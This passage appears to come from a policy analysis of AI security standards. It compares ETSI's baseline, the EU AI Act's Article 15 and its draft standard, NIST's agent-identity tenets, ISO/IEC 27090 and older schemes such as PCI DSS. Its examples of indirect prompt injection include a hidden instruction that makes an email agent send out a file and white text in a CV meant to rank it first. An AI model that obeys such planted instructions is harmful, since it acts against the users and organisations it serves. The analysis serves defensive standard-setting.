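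A list written only for chatbots would waste less effort, but it would not limit where the coding agent can send data or give the hospital a fallback. A list of only the controls that every system needs would contain pre-release testing, logging, an inventory and a route for reporting vulnerabilities, which is roughly what a baseline like ETSI's contains. These controls are worth having in all three organisations, but they do little about the attacks specific to each.

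Conditional requirements can keep everything in one document. ETSI's rule on permissions applies only where an AI system interacts with other systems, so it covers the coding agent but not the simplest chatbot. A publisher could write dozens of such conditions, or issue separate profiles for particular industries. But each organisation then has to work out which conditions apply, and a small firm may get this wrong.

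### Two companies that both comply

Many of the controls in the table above are wasted, so ETSI is sensible to let operators weigh cost against risk tolerance. This also means two companies can buy the same agent, follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection.

Suppose an isolated environment for a coding agent costs $60,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious compromise from 10% to 2%. A bank that would lose $5 million in a compromise avoids an average of $400,000 a year in losses (0.08 × $5 million), so it buys the environment. A start-up that would lose $400,000 avoids only $32,000 a year, so it doesn't. Both have analysed the risk and applied the provision properly, but the start-up is five times as likely to suffer a serious compromise.

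The start-up's decision looks worse if other people depend on its software. If a compromise would also cost its customers $3 million, the environment would save $272,000 a year in total, far more than it costs. But ETSI refers to *corporate* risk tolerance, which a company can reasonably read as covering only its own losses. A hospital could likewise leave out patients' losses when it decides how much to spend on securing its triage tool. ETSI could improve the provision by requiring operators to count losses to people outside the organisation, although these would be hard to estimate and companies would have a reason to underestimate them.

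An organisation's size also affects coverage. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 70% of employers with more than 100,000 staff had increased their focus on threat intelligence in response to geopolitical tension, compared with 30% of those with 1,000 or fewer. A control that depends on someone reading about new attacks is therefore likely to work better in large organisations.

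### How many organisations check their AI tools

The Forum's surveys are the best available evidence on adoption, though they measure whether organisations assess the security of their AI tools, not whether they follow a particular standard. In the 2026 survey, 64% of organisations did so, up from 37% in the 2025 survey that Cisco quoted. In 2026, 94% of respondents also called AI the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity.

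The share of organisations that review their tools has risen to 64%, a large improvement in one year. However, only 40% of all organisations review their tools periodically, while 24% do so once. A single review would miss a calendar service whose owner rewrites its tool description after approval. About a third of organisations still have no review process.

AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the 2026 figures come from a survey of 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries. Respondents probably work for organisations that take security more seriously than most. The World Economic Forum wrote the survey report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services.

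Inside an organisation, the problem is often that the security team doesn't know what to check. ETSI requires a comprehensive inventory of assets. Most evidence on how complete such inventories are comes from companies that sell ways to improve them.

DNSFilter, which sells software that blocks unwanted internet traffic, surveyed IT staff and found that 46.1% had seen an employee connect an unapproved AI tool to a company account. About 20% said that such a connection had caused a security incident. Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026) reports that only 0.5% of respondents said employees used more than ten AI tools, but 15.2% of the organisations on DNSFilter's network connected to more than ten AI vendors.

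DNSFilter presents this as a thirtyfold gap, which exaggerates how little IT staff know. The typical organisation on the network connected to five vendors, and 55.3% of respondents reported three to five tools, so the usual answer was about right. The survey and the network data also cover different groups, and some connections may come from AI features inside other software. The respondents seem to have missed the minority of organisations where AI use has spread widely, which have the most to lose from a bad inventory.

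Other vendors report the following:

- Nudge Security found a median of seven agents among customers that had any, and about 44% of those customers had more than ten. More than half had agents on at least two platforms.
- OneTrust, which sells governance software, found that 33% of respondents reported employees using unapproved tools and only 5% said that coordination and accountability were defined across the AI life cycle (Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026)).
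- Reco, which sells security for online business software, found that 80% of the AI tools at 62 enterprises ran without oversight from IT, according to Cawley (2026), in *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT*.

Reco's 80% is a share of tools and doesn't reflect how much each one is used, so a tool that one employee tried once may count as much as one that holds the customer database.

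The wording of a question can change the result a lot. SailPoint, which sells identity security, says that 79% of enterprises have agents in production and just 2% have identity controls designed for them. The same research, reported in Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026), found that 24% "govern agentic security". However the two questions differed, a reader who saw only the 2% would get a much gloomier picture.

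These figures suggest that reach depends on both the share of organisations that follow a standard and the share of their systems they apply it to. If 60% of organisations follow a standard but each applies it to only half of its AI systems, reach is 30%. In the earlier invented calculation, a standard with a reach of 60% stopped about 22% of attacks. A reach of 30% would cut that to about 11%, and adding more attacks to the standard's list would not make up the difference.

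### Giving each agent an identity

An inventory of agents is much easier to keep if each agent has its own identity. NIST is working on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project is a useful test of whether existing standards together already cover what organisations need.

In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described bad habits in how people use AI agents. People share their passwords with agents, leave long-lived access keys in configuration files, or run agents on a laptop with access to everything the user can reach. They also require human approval so often that users click "allow" without reading. None of these problems is new, but with excessive access, an agent can do more damage than a person can in the same time.

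On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors from NIST and MITRE set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are higher. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the model's decisions about what to try, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

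Several tenets have to work together to stop a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own legitimate authority. The hijacked email agent is an example. Suppose a user asks it to summarise the day's meetings. The request carries the user's identity and a permission that covers only reading the calendar. When a hidden instruction makes the model try to email a file, ordinary software checks the permission and refuses. The attack could have succeeded if the permission had also covered sending mail, or if the model had decided whether to allow the email.

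NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. For agents inside a company, existing standards meet much of the need. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and SPIFFE gives running software an identity that other software can verify. The gaps are mostly at the organisation's boundaries. When one agent passes work to another, the second needs proof of who made the original request and what they allowed, and the specifications for carrying that information are still being developed. Companies that deal with the public have little control over their customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from the customers. NIST also says that there may be no standards for how and when to ask a person for approval.

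Least privilege is difficult for a different reason. A company can give a payroll program exactly the permissions it needs because it knows what the program will do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are unpredictable. For example, an engineer who tells a coding agent to fix a failing test doesn't know in advance whether it will need the database.

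People working on identity for AI agents disagree about how much of the existing framework to keep. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, argues in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) that traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, while agents can be short-lived and act for many users at once. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, had planned to extend its risk framework to agents but concluded that they needed a separate one (Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*). Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says that more of those advising the agency want to adapt existing standards than replace them. He also says that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of project (Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*).

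There is a strong case for one shared standard for identity. If the vendor's agent proves its identity in a way the business's mail server can't read, the log goes back to showing only Anna's name. Companies can choose different filters without affecting each other, but they have to agree on how an agent identifies itself.

Even a complete identity standard would cover only some AI systems. The project NIST proposed in February left out systems that only retrieve information or only run a model, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. The retailer's chatbot would fall outside it, which is reasonable because the bot has no permissions to abuse. NIST expects organisations to apply the tenets to covered agents according to the risk of each agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. Two companies could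 therefore apply the tenets to the same coding agent but give it different access.

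## How differences between countries affect coverage

Two companies can apply the same standard to the same agent and end up with different protection. Protection differs even more between countries, because each country decides whether companies must follow a technical document. Suppose the vendor of the email agent has customers in Germany, Britain, Texas, Australia and China. Any of them can download ETSI's baseline for free, but whether it matters in a contract, an inspection or a lawsuit depends on where the customer is.

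### How a technical document gains force

Most security documents are voluntary at first. A company follows one because it is useful or impresses customers, and can do so in any country without asking permission.

A national standards body can then adopt the text as its own. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European standards outside telecommunications, have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. Each member must adopt every finished European Standard unchanged as a national standard. The standard is still voluntary, but it no longer competes with a different national one.

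Procurement is often the quickest way for a standard to take effect in another country. A British hospital can require a vendor in Texas to follow an ETSI document by writing it into the contract. Buyers may do this for reasons other than security. Mondaq reports that customers increasingly asked for the Model Context Protocol in requests for proposals in early 2026 because they didn't want to depend on one vendor.

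A standard has the most force when the law cites it. Legislators can copy its requirements into binding rules or, as the EU usually does, accept it as one way of showing compliance. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator treats its product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise (Help Net Security, *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment*, 2026). A company can ignore the standard, but then has to prove compliance on its own.

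Voluntary guidance can also be used in court. Mondaq's article predicts that companies will adopt NIST's guidance on agents, regulators will borrow from it, and plaintiffs' lawyers will cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. This is a lawyer's forecast rather than a record of decided cases, but it is plausible.

### European Standards and harmonised standards

A European Standard becomes harmonised only if the European Commission requested it to support a particular law and then cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

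EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one. Its foreword mentions no Commission request, it lists the AI Act only as background reading, and it has no annex matching its provisions to articles of the Act. ETSI can write harmonised standards, though, and is drafting 17 candidates for that status under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products and software.

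ETSI notes that its developers "can be" providers under the AI Act and its system operators can be deployers. A company could use its ETSI records as evidence that it takes security seriously, but they give it no legal presumption of conformity with the Act, even if it follows all 72 provisions.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main provision on attacks is Article 15. European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text, under which high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers also need technical solutions for five named problems:

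- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The EU AI Act's list of attacks doesn't include prompt injection, although researchers had named and described its indirect form more than a year before the EU adopted the Act. Prompt injection still falls under the general duty, and a hidden instruction is arguably an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the list as open-ended. They also point out that its last item, "model flaws", has no established meaning in machine learning, so it is unclear what that item adds.

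Nolte and colleagues propose that a weakness is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with ordinary software that follows rules written by people. Take a system that sorts job applications, since recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. If an applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV to rank it first, rule-based software would ignore it, so the weakness is AI-specific. Hiding a list of desirable skills would also work on an old-fashioned keyword search, so that weakness is not AI-specific, and the provider has to deal with it under the general duty.

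Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that legislators set a lower standard for attacks because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over attackers. The Act also accepts that some risk will remain after a provider has taken reasonable measures, so Article 15 does not demand complete protection, which no provider could deliver.

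Article 15's bigger limit is that it covers only high-risk systems. An ordinary email agent, the retailer's chatbot and the coding agent from the previous section probably don't qualify. The hospital's triage tool would if it is used in emergency care. For the others, the Act imposes at most some transparency duties.

The companies that train large language models have separate obligations under the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for these models. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

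### The standard meant to support Article 15

CEN and CENELEC are writing the standard that would give Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act its technical detail. The draft, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the German comment period closed on 15 July, according to the national standards body, DIN (2026). Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

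prEN 18282 organises its measures around Article 15(5) of the AI Act. It has a clause for each of the five problems in the article, and each clause goes through the Act's verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. One extra clause, which starts on page 35 and ends by page 36, covers threats to generative AI, including language models. Data poisoning gets about two pages. The imbalance follows from the legal text, but it means the attacks on today's most widely used systems probably get the least detail.

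In other respects prEN 18282 is more specific than ETSI's baseline. It has separate clauses on what testers should assume the attacker knows and on acceptance criteria, both of which an assessor needs to judge whether a system "withstands" an attack. But a provider that cannot reasonably use a given technique may substitute another and justify the choice in its documentation. The standard does not cover conventional cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC intend companies to use it alongside other harmonised standards, and state that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. So it was never meant to cover all adversarial threats on its own, even for high-risk systems in the EU.

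CEN and CENELEC had already missed two deadlines for the AI Act standards when they decided in October 2025 to speed up the work. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote, and they would deal with the comments in the next version. If they apply this to prEN 18282, a national body that asked in July for a fuller clause on prompt injection may have to wait for the second edition.

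A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. These dates no longer depend on the standards. If prEN 18282 comes out on schedule, suppliers of recruitment software will have less than 11 months to apply it.

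In practice they may have less. So far the Commission has cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that its presumption covers only Article 17, on quality management systems. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards office, already listed EN 18286 as published in July, and the Commission cited it in October. With a similar gap of two months or more, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in mid-March 2027 at the earliest. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, gives some reason to hope for a short gap, because the Commission had agreed to check each draft's eligibility before it went out for comment.

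### The United States, Britain, Australia and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. NIST's documents are voluntary, and so is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched on 17 February 2026. The initiative has three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative itself does not make agent risk a compliance obligation, although Mondaq's article predicted that NIST's work would.

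Some US states have gone further. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety practices, but lets them choose which standards. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also from 2025, protects companies in certain circumstances if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework. The profile is a guide to managing risk and not a technical security standard, but a court would have to interpret it to decide whether a company had complied.

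Britain relies on a voluntary government code, from which ETSI developed its baseline. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the government plans to update the code to match the ETSI text. Britain is also likely to adopt the standard for the EU's AI Act because it is still a member of CEN and CENELEC. BSI's *BS EN 18282* (2026) is the draft of that standard under a British number. Britain's national catalogue could then contain two European texts on AI security, one aligned with the government's code and the other written to support a law that applies to British firms only if they do business in the EU.

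Australia often adopts ETSI's work. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* lists three Australian government bodies among ETSI's members and gives an example of a European standard becoming compulsory in Australia. Since 4 March 2026, suppliers of smart devices there have had to meet security rules based on EN 303 645, ETSI's standard for consumer devices. Australia hasn't done the same with the AI baseline, but it could.

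China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer such services to the public responsible for what their models generate. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The measures don't name a technical standard, but China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements in a 2024 technical document and then in a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, though companies that need the regulator's approval have a reason to follow it.

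| Legal text | Who has to follow it | Technical security standard it names |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | None; harmonised standards are to supply the detail |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | None |
| Texas AI governance act | Developers and deployers of AI in the state | None, but it names NIST's risk profile |
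| UK code of practice | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Due to align with ETSI's baseline |
| Australia's smart-device rules | Suppliers of consumer devices | Based on an ETSI standard, though not the one for AI |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI to the public | None; national standards supply the detail |

None of these texts clearly requires a company to protect an email agent that only its own staff use. The agent is probably not high-risk in the EU, it isn't a public service in China, and its vendor is unlikely to count as a frontier developer in California. General laws on data protection and product security may still apply, but AI-specific protection would have to come from a voluntary standard that the company chooses or its customers insist on.

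### Differences that translation cannot remove

Some differences between countries are only in wording. One example is the US government's switch from "AI" to "SI" (super intelligence). According to ExecutiveGov, the order making this change applies to agencies' official publications but does not change the wording of statutes. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A crosswalk can handle this by listing "SI system" alongside "AI system".

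The change still causes some trouble. Researchers outside the US government generally use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people, so a foreign reader could think that NIST's advice doesn't apply to a spam filter. The Texas law refers to the latest version of a NIST profile with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. If NIST reissued the profile under an SI title, a court would probably accept it as the same document, but it might take a lawsuit to settle that.

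Other differences are substantive, most clearly those over harmful content. NIST's taxonomy classifies a harmful answer as a security matter if an attacker had to get around the model's restrictions to obtain it. Nolte and colleagues similarly place jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. ETSI plans to cover deepfakes and misinformation in a separate technical report on generative AI.

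In China, a model can fail a security requirement because of the content it generates, even with no attacker involved. The 2024 technical document lists 31 security risks, and most of them concern what a model might generate, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". It tells developers to test the model on questions it should refuse and to make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. European or American customers would expect a model to answer some of those questions. A crosswalk can put the Chinese requirement in the same row as a European or American one, but no single setting of the model will satisfy customers in both markets.

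Countries also differ on who is responsible for a failure. The EU puts most duties on the provider of a high-risk system and some on the deployer. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, Italy has had criminal penalties since 30 September for failing to adopt the required technical safeguards or human oversight for such systems, so liability can differ even within the EU. China holds service providers responsible for generated content as if they had produced it themselves. In the United States, responsibility depends largely on contracts and negligence suits. A standard can give the roles common names, as ETSI's does, but liability would still depend on each country's law.

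Reporting rules differ in what triggers them and how fast a company has to act. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. If the email agent is a product under that law, its vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition depends on things like death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the theft of passwords through that flaw would be unlikely to qualify. The federal practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October include notifying the government, but they are voluntary and concern agents that act without instructions.

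A common form for incident reports would save vendors from describing the same attack in several formats. ISO and IEC are working on one, ISO/IEC 25870, which would define the data that a report should contain. Each country would still decide which attacks need a report.

Secrecy is harder to compare because governments don't publish what they hold back. In July, NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers can't see. This stops vendors from training for the test, but an assessor in Tokyo or Berlin can't rerun it and has to trust the American result. The National Security Agency helped write the October practices and also collects foreign intelligence, which gives it a reason to keep some attack methods secret. A shared catalogue will tend to lack those methods.

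The drafting of standards isn't fully open. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure that the bodies writing the harmonised AI standards work more transparently (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). DIN also charges from €149.80 for the draft of EN 18282, a price that won't trouble a large vendor but may put off a volunteer who wants to check whether the draft covers an attack.

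### International routes

ISO is the obvious place for a worldwide standard, since its members include the standards bodies of all the countries discussed here. On 14 October 2026, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO (2026) describes as guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating AI-specific security threats throughout a system's life.

ISO/IEC 27090 contains guidance, not requirements, so an auditor can't certify a company against it the way they can with ISO/IEC 27001. According to ISO27001security, a website that follows these standards, the draft gave each threat about a page, covering what the threat is, what an attack could cause, and how to detect and mitigate it. A page is a good length for someone new to data poisoning, but much too short for an engineer choosing between a filter and a design like CaMeL.

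Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes the slow pace to the effort of aligning everyone involved and finding generally acceptable wording. But a text that China, the United States and Germany could all accept has a chance of reaching companies in all three countries.

Governments can move faster when they write guidance jointly. In November 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies published guidelines for secure AI development. Agencies from 18 countries, including Britain and the United States but not China, endorsed them, and no parliament had to vote. The guidelines then fed into the British code, the code into ETSI's specification, and the specification into a European Standard that national bodies have adopted. This process took about two years and is the best example so far of a shared text gaining force across borders.

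On 7 October the European Commission proposed a reform that would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European standards system and coordinate European positions in international bodies more closely, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). If the European Parliament and the member states agree to it, an international text on agent security might one day support EU law without CEN or CENELEC rewriting it first.

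### Whether a shared baseline is possible

A shared baseline looks achievable because much of it already exists. ETSI lists American, British, Australian, German and G7 publications among its sources, and national standards bodies voted to approve its text. Governments that disagree about free speech can still accept the basic controls, which are that a company should know what AI systems it has, limit their permissions, keep logs and test before release. Australia has already based binding rules for smart devices on an ETSI text, which is an encouraging precedent.

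Countries could spare vendors many repeated checks by accepting a single assessment of the requirements they share. If five countries each impose 40 requirements, a vendor that has to prove compliance separately in each goes through 200 checks. If 24 of those requirements are the same everywhere and all five countries accept one assessment of them, the number falls to 24 + 5 × 16, or 104. If only eight are the same, it falls only to 168, so the benefit depends heavily on how many requirements the countries share.

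The case against a common standard is that negotiators can always reach agreement by removing whatever someone objects to, which may leave only a set of headings. A standard that gives each threat a page and leaves "withstand" undefined is already close to this. If a hundred countries adopted ETSI's baseline, it would apply much more widely but still wouldn't require anyone to approve the email agent's outgoing messages. Governments might also treat the baseline as sufficient and put off stricter rules.

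That objection is strong against a standard that sets the level of protection, but weaker against one that sets the method of measuring it. Countries could agree on how to test an agent against hidden instructions, using testers who know the defence and counting every attempt, and each could set its own pass mark. A country that allowed no successes in 300 varied attempts would be setting the 1% limit again, while one that allowed three would accept an attack success rate of up to about 2.6%. The vendor would run the test once, and buyers in different countries could use the same report.

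The method would not help when countries' content rules contradict each other. The vendor then has to sell different versions of the agent in different countries or stay out of some of them.

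## What incomplete and combined standards achieve

A baseline that many countries can accept will leave out attacks that some of them worry about. Other areas of computer security have relied on incomplete standards for decades. The records of a British certification scheme and the payment-card industry's rules for merchants show roughly what partial coverage achieves.

### Five controls and an insurance figure

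Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the British government launched in 2014, requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts and malware protection. Anne W, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the list's origin in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. A forerunner of the agency had investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but their techniques were not cutting-edge, and one or more of the five controls would have stopped them getting further.

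The scheme's designers did not try to cover every attack, because they expected most attackers to reuse a few common methods. If that is true, a standard that addresses only those methods can still stop a large share of actual attacks.

Insurance data seem to support the bet. Anne W reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones, a figure from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), by the security vendor CyberSmart, cites the agency's 2023 annual review, which put the difference between certified and uncertified holders of the same policy at 80%. The 80% figure is probably the better comparison because both groups had the same insurance.

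Neither figure separates the effect of the controls from the effect of which companies apply for a certificate. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held one in February 2024, which is about 0.6%. Firms in such a small group, most of them volunteers, were probably already more careful than average. The table shows how much of the reduction would be due to the controls under different assumptions about how often certified firms would have made claims without them.

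| Claims the certified firms would have made without the controls | Effect of the controls if the gap is 92% | Effect if the gap is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| As many as other firms | 92% | 80% |
| Half as many | 84% | 60% |
| A third as many | 76% | 40% |
| A fifth as many | 60% | None |

Selection alone could explain the 92% difference in claims only if the certified firms had been less than one-twelfth as likely to claim as other firms before certification. That is hard to believe, so the controls probably do some good, but the true effect could easily be half the advertised effect. Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because a firm that received free cover with its certificate may forget it has any, unlike a firm that paid for a policy.

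Some firms certify only because a government contract requires it. Comparing their claims before and after certification would be a fairer test, since caution was not their reason for certifying.

Even if the 92% is entirely due to the controls, it applies to very few organisations. If claims were spread evenly over the 5 million organisations, certification would prevent about 0.55% of claims (0.92 × 0.6%). The standard has only five controls, about as few as a security standard can have, so keeping a standard short is evidently not enough to get it widely adopted.

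### Breaches under the payment-card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has much greater reach because the card companies can enforce it. It applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data, and a merchant that breaks it may face fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month. The 2016 version has 851 controls.

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) describes how auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant in September 2013, and in November it suffered a massive data breach. Certification therefore doesn't guarantee security, but one case can't show how much the standard reduces the risk of a breach. Measuring that would require comparing breach rates among compliant and non-compliant merchants, and the comparison could overstate or understate the standard's effect.

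One problem is that investigators search a merchant's systems for lapses after a breach, and with 851 controls they will often find one. If a merchant meets each control on 99.9% of days, and lapses are independent, it meets all of them on only 43% of days (0.999^851). Investigators would then find a lapse more than half the time, even if no lapse contributed to the breach. A finding that most breached merchants were non-compliant would therefore be weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches.

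Merchant size creates the opposite bias. Audits depend on how many transactions a merchant handles, and busy merchants are also the ones that attackers most want to rob. Suppose that an audit halves the risk of a breach for every merchant:

| | Large merchants | Small merchants | Overall breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 900, of which 4% suffer a breach | 900, of which 0.5% do | 2.25% |
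| Not audited | 100, of which 8% do | 8,100, of which 1% do | 1.1% |

In these invented figures, audited merchants suffer breaches twice as often as the rest, although the audit has protected every merchant that had one. Selection bias makes Cyber Essentials look more effective than it is, because careful firms volunteer for it, and could make PCI DSS look useless or even harmful.

A certificate also reflects a merchant's security at its best. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that organisations often put off fixing weaknesses, then assign one or two full-time employees to fix them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Some then do little more until the next audit.

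### Faults in the standards themselves

Standards have problems besides poor upkeep. Stevens and colleagues asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed a standard perfectly. Six researchers read three American standards line by line, much as Madhavan and colleagues later did with AI documents. The standards were PCI DSS, the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075), and one of the security standards for the electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6).

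| Standard | Controls | Security concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Concerns per 100 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 | 26 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 5 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 27 |

The total is 148 concerns. Stevens and colleagues call the grid standard the strongest of the three. It has the fewest concerns, but per control it has as many as the tax rules and five times as many as PCI DSS. Four compliance experts checked 49 of the concerns, a sample weighted towards the serious ones. They confirmed 36 from experience, thought 10 plausible and rejected three.

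Most of the concerns are gaps or vague wording, but a few of the rules made security worse. The tax rules required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. PCI DSS had extra audit checks only for merchants that used automated monitoring, so a manager could avoid the checks by not using it. An AI standard could make the same kind of mistake, for example by requiring a hospital's triage tool to refuse messages about overdoses.

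An organisation can make up for an incomplete standard, as New York City's cybersecurity agency did. The tax rules did not protect the names of a taxpayer's spouse or dependants, which an attacker could use in a targeted phishing email. The city's experts rejected this concern because they encrypt the whole tax record. They also had two measures that were not in the rules, a board that reviewed every requested change to a system and an automatic alert when a new device joined the network. A smaller organisation might do only what the rules require.

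Other standards can fill gaps too, so a gap in one document doesn't always leave the organisation that follows it exposed. Stevens and colleagues judged each document on its own, although organisations use other documents alongside it. The grid expert, who had helped write the standards, confirmed only one of the nine concerns put to him and called seven merely plausible, partly because other standards in the same series cover some of the weaknesses.

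### From a name to a setting

Many organisations will protect their AI systems with several documents that do different jobs. For the email agent, the work would run roughly as follows:

1. NIST's taxonomy gives the attack a name, indirect prompt injection.
2. MITRE ATLAS supplies cases of attackers using the method.
3. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, supplies measures. Examples are least privilege and information flow enforcement, which means controlling where data may go.
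4. A profile or an overlay tells the team which of those measures matter most for this kind of system and how to adapt them.

Researchers have already joined some of these steps. Nguyen and colleagues point to SAFE-AI, a companion report to ATLAS that maps ATLAS threats to SP 800-53 controls.

The fourth step matters because SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and enhancements, most of them written with ordinary computer systems in mind. A profile ranks outcomes, such as "people and programs have only the access they need", for a particular setting. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them, for example by specifying that information flow enforcement for an email agent means sending no private data to an unapproved address without a person's consent.

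NIST is preparing both a profile and control overlays for AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026 to prepare for a fuller public draft. They describe the overlays, then still in development, as the more practical companion to the profile. The profile was never a candidate for a single standard because it supplements other frameworks.

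The profile applies the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is mainly about attacks on AI. A company looking for help with its email agent would have to pick out the relevant entries from about 70 pages of tables that show all three areas side by side. NIST asked reviewers whether this layout was useful.

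When documents build on one another, attacks can be left out at each step. If 90% of the attacks in the taxonomy have an entry in the knowledge base, 90% of those have a matching control, and the overlay selects 90% of those controls, only 73% of the attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the company's list of things to do. Documents that do the same job can cover more attacks together, because one may include attacks that another omits.

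### Adding one standard to another

An audit by Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. OWASP's list for agents covered 65.3% and ATLAS covered 52.8%. A company that used both could cover anywhere from 65.3%, if ATLAS covers nothing that OWASP's list misses, to 100%, if ATLAS covers everything the list misses.

If the gaps were independent, ATLAS would cover the same share of the 67 threats OWASP misses as of the 126 OWASP covers. The two would together miss 0.347 × 0.472 of the list, or 16%. ATLAS would add about 35 threats to OWASP's 126, bringing combined coverage to about 84% of the 193.

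These figures count moderate guidance as coverage. If only direct and specific mitigations count, OWASP covers 14.5% and ATLAS 9.8%. Together they cover at most 24.3%, or about 23% if their gaps are independent. Both documents offer mostly general advice, so a company that uses both still gets mostly general advice.

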